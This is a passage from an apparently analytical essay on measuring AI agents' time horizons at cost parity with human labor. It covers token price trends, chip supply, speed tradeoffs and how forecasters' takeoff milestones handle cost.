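Suppose an agent first completes a task at m times the human cost, and the price of that performance then falls by a factor of f each year. After T years the agent costs m / f^T times as much as a person. Setting this equal to one gives the delay until cost parity:

T = ln(m) / ln(f)

| Cost of the first success | f = 3 | f = 10 | f = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times human cost | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
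| 10 times human cost | 2.1 years | 1 year | 11 months |
| 100 times human cost | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.8 years |

Because the time to parity depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, a tenfold error in that cost moves parity by only a year when f is 10. The rate of decline matters more. At Zhu's 40% a year, f is about 1.7, and a task that starts at ten times human cost would take four and a half years to reach parity.

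The rate also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Astra tied Fable 5.1 at less than half the cost eight days after Artificial Analysis published Fable 5.1's results, which fits that explanation. If the rate slows steadily over the two years, a task that starts at ten times human cost reaches parity in about seven months, and one that starts at 100 times takes about 16 months.

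The price of agent work may fall more slowly than the price of answering benchmark questions. Much of the price decline comes from small models that companies train to imitate large ones. Epoch AI notes that these models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall, and that a model below some size probably can't be a capable general agent.

A person's time for instructions and checking doesn't get cheaper with the tokens. If that time costs a share c of the human price, and m counts only the agent's own bill, the delay becomes:

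T = ln(m / (1 − c)) / ln(f)

When m and f are both 10, the delay grows from 12 months to about 15 if c is 0.4, and to 24 if c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the agent never reaches parity, however cheap its tokens become.

Many tasks have no delay between agents first completing them and reaching cost parity. Successful runs near the horizon in METR's data typically used tokens worth about 3% of the human labor, so m was already far below one when agents first managed those tasks. The formula matters for work that agents first complete by brute force, or for buyers who spend freely. OpenAI's survey yields an estimate that its researchers' agents cost 3.75 times as much as the labor they replaced. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same work would reach parity in about six months. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about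 every month, so they are buying more or better work instead of waiting for the same work to get cheaper.

### Enough agents for all the work

Even if agents reach parity with human labor on a task, there may be too few chips to run enough agents to do all such work at that price.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It also estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could supply when running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

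| Text the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Agents are near the bottom of this table because they repeatedly reread long records of their own work. In the last row, demand from engineers alone could be eight times what the chips can produce.

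The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimates that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while computing power rose 2.6-fold.

The two figures differ because arithmetic is only part of running a model. To write each token, the chips also read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the stored context from memory, and pass results to one another. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory is idle much of the time. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore built an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations per second. Li combined this index with chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold figure, and newer chips account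 for most of the difference.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' output of AI chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly two billion agents with cheap models. These are numbers of agents running, not workers replaced, and many of the agents would be working on attempts that fail.

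Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At current prices, demand would then grow about 2.9-fold a year relative to supply. If a 1% price increase cuts demand by 1%, the price of tokens from large models would have to rise at the same rate to keep the two in balance. With Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in capacity, the price would have to rise about 2.2-fold a year.

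The demand figure is the weaker of the two. It comes mainly from the total tokens that Google and other providers process, and Epoch doesn't know how many of those come from large models. Better small models could also take over much of the work. Still, Epoch notes that Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. A shortage would also explain why Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, but so would a few months without a notable new model, because half of the index's total decline came in two months.

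A chip shortage would affect low-paid work first. Suppose an agent costs $20 for each hour of human work it replaces, and it can do two jobs, one paying $120 an hour and the other $30. The agent is below parity in both. If companies hiring for the first job bid the price of tokens up threefold, the agent costs $60. That is still half the wage in the first job, but it is twice the wage in the second, so the agent is now above parity there even though its ability hasn't changed.

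### Paying for speed

Companies can also pay more for faster agents. Reading a model's weights from memory takes the same time for one user as for several hundred, so providers serve many users together to spread the cost. When they serve fewer users at once, each gets an answer sooner but pays more per token.

In Epoch's simplified model of a 72-chip Nvidia system, writing 1,000 tokens for each user takes about 1.3 seconds with 870 users at once and about 0.9 seconds with 87. Serving the smaller group cuts each user's wait by 30% but makes each token cost seven times as much. Real systems also have fixed delays that serving fewer users doesn't shorten, so the same increase in cost probably buys a smaller speedup. Above about 870 users, everyone's output slows and the system produces no more in total.

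The number of agents that a data center can run therefore depends on how fast they have to be. Artificial Analysis now measures how many coding agents hardware can run per megawatt at set speeds. Some speed gains require few extra resources, though. Providers can have a small model predict the next few tokens and the main model check them all in one pass, which Epoch estimates can triple output speed.

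Whether to pay for speed depends on how much waiting costs the user. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 writes 66 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. A run that writes 150,000 tokens takes about 38 minutes, and those tokens cost $7.50. If Fable followed the exchange rate above, the user could save 11 minutes for an extra $45, which is worthwhile only if an hour of waiting costs at least about $240. That is twice an engineer's wage, and most engineers can do something else in the meantime. Where a delay is costly, however, tokens can be cheap enough to make the extra speed affordable. If an agent's tokens cost 3% as much as human labor, they would still cost only 21% as much at seven times the price.

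Lower prices don't remove the steps that have to happen in order, such as writing each token after the one before or waiting for an experiment. If the 38-minute run had to wait for a training job of two and a half hours, a typical length in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the whole task would take 188 minutes. A model twice as fast would shorten it by 10%, and an infinitely fast one by only 20%. Running the experiment on faster chips would help more.

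### Whether prices cover costs

If providers sell tokens at a loss, agents look cheaper than they are. Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that part of the price decline may come from investors subsidizing customers.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the subsidy is small. Its November 2 securities filing reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Epoch estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter. Even if all of that went to serving customers rather than training new models, customers paid about $1.70 for every dollar of computing. Epoch guesses that serving OpenAI's models costs half their price.

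Anthropic would have needed about 3% more revenue to break even on operations, and it had made an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, so the chip shortage may already be raising its costs. These totals combine subscriptions with per-token sales, and some heavy subscribers may well cost more to serve than they pay.

A subsidy also couldn't explain much of the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of matching o3's science score fell 725-fold. If o3's price had covered its full cost and Luna's covered only half, the underlying cost would still have fallen more than 360-fold.

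Future prices depend partly on spending the companies have already promised. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year, the company can sell that capacity at high prices. If demand falls short, some chips would sit idle, and Anthropic would have reason to sell tokens at any price above the cost of running the chips.

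## Whether takeoff should be tracked by horizon at cost parity

An agent's price can change while its abilities stay the same, so anyone who uses time horizons to track takeoff has to decide whether to include cost in the measure. METR's David Rein said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR would be a lot more concerned about AI speeding up its own development once horizons reached 40 hours, when people might be able to delegate weeks of work to AI efficiently. The best agents' horizons are now about that long, but few companies would delegate much to an agent that cost ten times as much as a person.

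Cost parity is a good threshold for when AI agents replace ordinary labor. But it would come too late to warn of dangerous capabilities, and AI companies are unlikely to wait for it before using agents in their own research.

### Three horizons for one agent

Let t be the human task duration, w the hourly wage and q the required reliability. A horizon with limits on both cost and time is the longest t for which:

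P(success, with cost ≤ r · w · t and wall-clock time ≤ t / s) ≥ q

Here r is the highest cost ratio allowed for an attempt, and s is the minimum ratio of the agent's speed to a person's. Without either limit, this is the raw horizon. With only the cost limit, it is the affordable horizon, and with both, we can call it the fast affordable horizon. Adding a limit can shorten the horizon but not lengthen it.

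In a hypothetical example, an agent first completes half of the 40-hour tasks it attempts in January 2027. Each attempt takes 80 hours and costs $48,000, ten times the cost of hiring a person. After that, the cost of the same work falls tenfold each year and the running time halves.

| Measure | Requirement for a 40-hour horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Raw horizon | Half of attempts succeed | January 2027 |
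| Affordable horizon, a quarter of human cost | Half succeed for at most $1,200 | August 2028 |
| Fast affordable horizon, ten times human speed | Half succeed for at most $1,200 within 4 hours | May 2031 |

In January 2027, somebody with enough money could have AI do this work. By August 2028, companies could replace large numbers of people with AI, and by May 2031 a project made up of such tasks could finish in a tenth of the time.

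METR notes that real agents haven't been this slow, and they haven't been this expensive either. Rein said that METR's limit of about 8 million tokens per attempt kept the cost of the longer tasks to a tenth or less of what an expert would be paid. On those tasks, METR's raw horizon was in practice an affordable horizon capped at that fraction of human cost.

A cap equal to the human cost would be too loose to guarantee cost parity, because the company also pays for failed attempts and for checking. If checking an attempt costs a share v of the human cost, and p is the chance of success, the agent saves money only when:

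r + v < p

The condition is the same if a person takes over after one failed attempt. If a check costs 20% of what it costs a person to do the task, the cap has to be below 30% of that human cost at 50% reliability and below 60% at 80% reliability.

### The case for cost parity

Companies have little reason to replace people with something that costs more and does the same work. In a study of automation in the US economy, the economists Jones and Tonetti find that if automation is continuous, firms switch a task from labor to machines exactly when the two cost the same. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines now doing the task improve faster than human labor does.

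An agent at cost parity saves nothing on a task that costs $120 when a human does it. If the agent's price then falls tenfold in a year, it saves $108. The date of parity would mark the start of AI's economic effect on that task but wouldn't measure the effect's size. This is a reason to also publish horizons at lower ratios of agent cost to human cost.

Agents may not follow this pattern. If an agent's tokens cost 3% as much as human labor when it first becomes able to do a task, the company saves most of the labor cost as soon as it switches, unless checking the agent's work uses up the saving. Ability would then limit automation more than price would, and the raw horizon would indicate fairly well when companies switch.

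Another argument for a cost limit is that more spending can raise a raw horizon even if the models don't improve. Ord raised this concern when he compared METR's trend to Formula 1. In AISI's security tests, a 20-fold increase in the token budget raised the best models' 80% horizon from about two hours to 14. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, an increase of that size would take 13 months.

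A cap at cost parity would not have prevented this, because even the larger budget was only a few percent of an expert's cost. Comparing last year's models with this year's requires the same cap for both, whether 1% of human cost or 100%. The argument for choosing cost parity in particular is about AI replacing human labor.

Cost parity also gives takeoff a clearer endpoint. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, the natural meaning of a horizon is that people are better off hiring a human for coding tasks much longer than the horizon and using the model for much shorter ones. This horizon becomes infinite once AI is the better choice for tasks of every length.

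The time horizon METR measures for AI agents might never become infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) point out in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, that METR grades agents on their absolute success rate. An agent could therefore beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon, because its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon defined as the longest task an agent can do more cheaply than a human, on average, can also be longer than METR's, because it doesn't require a 50% success rate. Stakenborg's example agent had a raw horizon of five hours and spent about 12% of the human cost on each attempt. On METR's curve, it would be cheaper than a human on tasks of up to about 60 hours if checking were free. If each check took a fifth of the time a human needs for the task, the limit would drop to about 13 hours.

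### Dangerous capabilities, speed and wages

Cost parity is the wrong threshold for dangerous capabilities, which matter as soon as someone can use them, even at great expense. A 14-hour hacking task costs $1,680 in expert labor, so an agent at ten times the human cost would cost $16,800. A criminal group that extorted a million dollars with it would still make a large profit. The group may also be unable to hire an expert at any wage, in which case the human cost is irrelevant to its decision.

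The published raw horizon isn't quite the right measure either. If METR stops each attempt at a tenth of human cost, its result could miss what an attacker would achieve by spending a hundred times as much. To find out, an evaluator has to spend more than the human labor would cost. At ten times human cost, six attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would cost $5.8 million, so evaluators could afford this only for a few tasks that represent the worst dangers.

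Scientific discoveries raise a similar problem because nobody has to make the same discovery twice. If an agent spends $1 million to find a training method that saves $5 million on every later model, the method pays for itself the first time a company uses it. But if a researcher could have found it for $200,000 in the same time, the agent's success adds little to what the company could already do. The objection is strongest for results that no person could produce, which have no human cost to compare with.

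AI companies may also pay more than a person's wage to get work done sooner. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a bug left 1% of that computing idle, fixing it a day earlier would be worth about $1.1 million. An engineer paid $120 an hour would take more than four years to earn that much. A company facing such losses would use a faster agent even if it cost many times the engineer's wage.

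OpenAI's spending suggests that this is more than a theoretical possibility. At list prices, its median researcher's tokens in October cost 2.5 times as much as an engineer for an eight-hour day. OpenAI probably pays much less than list price, but it doesn't seem to limit its token spending to what an engineer would cost.

This objection is right about urgent work, but chips that run agents can't run experiments or serve customers at the same time, so an AI company has to weigh agents against other uses of its computing power. For the company's own research, the share of computing power that agents need is a better measure of their cost than a human wage.

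Speed should also be measured separately, because agents can get much cheaper without getting much faster. Lifland and Jurkovic compared models that reached the same score on a test of PhD-level science. The later model was about 300 times cheaper but only about 3.5 times as fast. But an agent that gets cheaper because it needs fewer tokens should also finish sooner.

Another difficulty is that an agent's affordable horizon depends on local wages. An agent that costs $20 for each hour of human work it replaces has a cost ratio of 17% where engineers earn $120 an hour and 200% where they earn $10. But if the agent's price falls tenfold a year, this twelvefold difference in wages delays parity by only 13 months in the lower-wage place. The effect on forecasts of takeoff is probably smaller still, because AI research is concentrated in places with high wages.

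Changes in wages over time could be more misleading. If agents halved the wage for programming, their cost relative to human labor would double, and the horizon at cost parity would shrink even though the agents were no worse. Using a fixed reference wage, adjusted only for inflation, would avoid this. Studies also need to use the same wage. Ord uses $120 an hour and METR used $150 in its work on the expenditure horizon, so the same agent looks 20% cheaper relative to people in METR's figures.

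### The thresholds forecasters already use

Several forecasts of takeoff already have conditions on cost or speed, and most state them in computing power instead of wages.

| Milestone | What AI has to do | Condition on cost | Condition on speed or quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | Any coding task the company's best engineer can do | 5% of the company's computing | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast |
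| Automated coder (AI Futures Model) | All the coding at an AI company | 5% of the company's computing | As productive as the human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Model) | All AI research and development | 1% for research judgment, 5% for coding | As good as if every researcher matched the best one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Model) | 95% of US remote jobs | Half of US AI computing for any tenth of those jobs | Three months to prepare |
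| 20% and 100% automation (Davidson) | That share of cognitive tasks | Profitable to adopt | Adoption possible within a year, with enough copies to replace people |
| Parity (Cotra) | AI research | None | Removing AI slows progress more than removing people |

Lifland and Jurkovic require that 5% of a company's compute be enough to run "30x as many agents" as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks "at 30x the speed" of the best engineer. In the AI Futures Model, an automated coder only has to match the human coding staff, and "the project can use 5% of their compute supply" to run it. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this efficiency requirement is weaker.

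The thresholds for an automated coder and a superhuman coder are on opposite sides of cost parity. For example, a company might spend $40 billion a year on computing, about Anthropic's recent rate, and employ 1,000 research engineers, an invented number. Five percent of its computing would cost $2 billion a year. An automated coder could use all of that to replace the 1,000 engineers, which is $1,000 for each hour of human work, or more than eight times a wage of $120. A superhuman coder has to do at least 900 times as much work for the same money, which is at most about $1.11 for each hour of human work, or less than 1% of the wage.

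A forecaster who treats these milestones as interchangeable could therefore be wrong by years. If prices fell tenfold a year and speed came only from using more compute, a 900-fold improvement would take about three years. The professional forecasters who contributed to *Timelines Forecast* considered this calculation but thought it too conservative. Their median for the cost and speed gap was 13.5 months, compared with 6.9 for Lifland and 6 for Jurkovic. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to four years, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

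The horizon in *Timelines Forecast* also requires the agent to finish a task "at least as quickly and cheaply as humans", so it is a fast affordable horizon with r and s both equal to one. Lifland and Jurkovic said that this requirement made no difference to METR's results, because METR had spent less than people would cost.

They also estimated from METR's data that agents in early 2025 were about 30 times cheaper than people in the median case, five to ten times cheaper on average, and about five times as fast, so they cut the adjustment for cost and speed to four months in their simpler forecast. But Jurkovic guessed that the first systems able to do a superhuman coder's work would be ten to 100 times too expensive to compete with engineers. If that is right, agents' raw horizon could reach the required length some time before they reach the milestone.

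#### Running enough copies

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if one copy can do it, but can automate the task only if "we can run enough copies for AI to replace every human doing those tasks." Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes within a year.

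In Davidson's model, the supply of computing for running AI rarely holds automation back. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy version of the report, it changes the length of takeoff by less than a year. The model's median takeoff lasts about three years, so a delay of several months would still be noticeable. The conclusion is also less certain for today's agents, because Epoch's estimates suggest that demand for them could outgrow the supply of chips.

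In Davidson's model, AI can also do a task with less training if it thinks for longer, so companies might reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of computing to run their AI. Davidson considers this one of the seven most important factors for the speed of takeoff. Measuring a raw horizon with a small budget would miss the effect of this extra computing, while measuring it with a huge budget could make the effect look like an improvement in the AI itself.

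Even affordable AI may take years to replace people. In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected about three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to all of them, but about ten years for companies to go from using it in 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would cause most of the delay. Davidson expected much less delay in AI research, where companies can deploy agents internally. They might keep their best AI for research instead of selling it, in which case a horizon based on market prices would not show the start of takeoff.

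The AI Futures Model sets a much looser compute limit for ordinary jobs. Its top-human-expert-dominating AI must be able to do any tenth of those jobs with "only 50% of the US's AI-relevant compute". Doing all of them at once could therefore take about five times the AI compute the US has, so AI could pass this milestone when there were far too few chips to replace most remote workers.

#### Cotra's parity

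On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines parity as the first point when removing the AIs from a sector "slows down progress in the sector more than getting rid of all the humans". This milestone is easy to confuse with cost parity. Suppose an AI company's research would run at 30% of its current pace without AI and 40% without people. The company has reached Cotra's parity, although losing its people would still slow its research by 60%. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when removing the people would slow it by less than 25%.

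Her definition doesn't explicitly include cost or speed, but both affect the result. Expensive or slow agents do less work with a given supply of chips, so removing them does less damage. A rich company could still reach this milestone before cost parity. If its agents cost twice as much as people for the same work and it spent ten times as much on agents as on staff, the agents would do five times as much work as the staff.

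Cotra's definition of supremacy does include cost. Supremacy is the point at which removing people would increase productivity, because involving them would no longer be worth the trouble or even the cost of their food. She expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year. If she is right, the choice between the two milestones matters less than the date of parity.

METR says AI research would reach Cotra's parity if agents were the better buy at every budget for all the work that goes into frontier AI, leaving no expenditure horizon. This is stricter than her wording requires, because agents could contribute more than people overall while people remained better value for some of the work.

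### Two cases for the next few years

Whether forecasters need the affordable horizon depends on how fast agents' costs grow relative to wages. The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data found doubling times of 3.0 to 3.3 months across its range of cost caps. If the raw horizon doubled every 3.0 months and the capped horizon every 3.3, the largest difference that range allows, the raw horizon would grow 16-fold in a year and the capped horizon 12.4-fold.

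If both horizons start at 40 hours, the raw horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours after 16.9 months and the capped horizon after 18.6. If the cap also halves the starting horizon, the capped horizon takes 21.9 months, five months longer than the raw one. That delay would matter to a company planning its hiring, but forecasters disagree by much more about other things.

Forecasters disagree about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten work-years on METR's scale, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. At the 4.5-month doubling time they assumed, the horizon would take about 29 months to grow from the shorter estimate to the longer. The shape of the trend matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model's predicted arrival of the automated coder could move from 2028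 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before.

Costs could also grow much faster than wages. Suppose an agent's cost for an hour of human work at its horizon starts at 5% of the human cost and doubles every six months. It reaches the human cost after:

6 × log₂(1 / 0.05) ≈ 26 months

If the raw horizon still doubled every three months, it would grow about 400-fold in that time, from 40 hours to eight work-years. METR's chart would look the same as in the first case, but beyond that point people would be cheaper than agents for tasks at the horizon.

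The gap between the raw horizon and the horizon at cost parity would then keep growing. A year after losing parity, the newest agents would cost four times as much as people for tasks at their horizon. If the price of the same work fell tenfold a year, agents would match human cost on those tasks about seven months later. The horizon at cost parity would double every 4.8 months instead of every three. Takeoff in the wider economy would continue, but more slowly than one would predict from the raw horizon.

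The 26-month figure also depends on what the initial 5% includes. If checking the agent's work costs 40% as much as having a human do the task, the cost of the agent itself can rise only to 60% before parity is lost. An employee who knows the code may also be ten times as fast as the contractors METR timed, which is within the range METR found on its own software.

| Starting point | Agent's bill at the start | Highest bill at parity | Time until parity is lost |
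|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 5% of human cost | 100% | 26 months |
| Including failures and two checks | 6% | 60% | 20 months |
| Compared with an employee ten times as fast | 50% | 100% | 6 months |

The reanalysis found no upward trend in the cost ratio, so the available data suggest that a cap would make little difference. But if the ratio began doubling every six months, raw horizons alone would not show it, so evaluators would have to publish the ratio for each new model.

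### What a useful report would contain

Evaluators can publish horizons at several cost caps, because no single cap suits every reader. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive, and thinks it will then be very important to measure the best success rate available at each cost. An agent's results could look like this, with invented figures and a reference wage of $120 an hour.

| Cap on each attempt, as a share of human cost | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Wall-clock time at the 50% horizon | Share of the bill spent on experiments |
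|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 10% |
| 25% | 30 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | 40% |
| 100% | 40 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours | 70% |
| 1,000% | 60 hours | 12 hours | 5 days | 80% |

If each check costs a fifth as much as doing the task by hand, a company using the agent at 50% reliability saves money under the 25% cap but loses money under the 100% cap, even before counting the longer wait. The higher cap adds only ten hours to the horizon. Someone assessing the agent's danger would use the bottom row, because anyone willing to pay can get its 60-hour horizon.

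Reports should list the cost of experiments separately from the cost of tokens because the two may respond to different changes. When experiments make up 70% to 90% of the total cost, as in most of METR's speedrun tests, halving the price of tokens cuts the total by only 5% to 15%, while a scaffold that ran fewer experiments could cut it much more. Reports should also include the cost of the experiments that people would need for the same work, so that both sides of the cost ratio include experiments.

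The cost of checking AI work should be reported in hours of skilled attention, so that readers can convert it at their own wages. This cost varies so much between kinds of work that each may need a separate horizon. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. Applying that horizon to research planning would badly overestimate how much labor AI could replace.

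The report should also separate wall-clock time from human attention, since many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, according to METR. For AI research, it should give the number of agents a company could run at that speed with a stated share of its computing, such as the 5% that AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model use. A company with enough chips for only ten such agents would get far less research done than one that could run 10,000, even if the agents had the same horizons and cost ratios.
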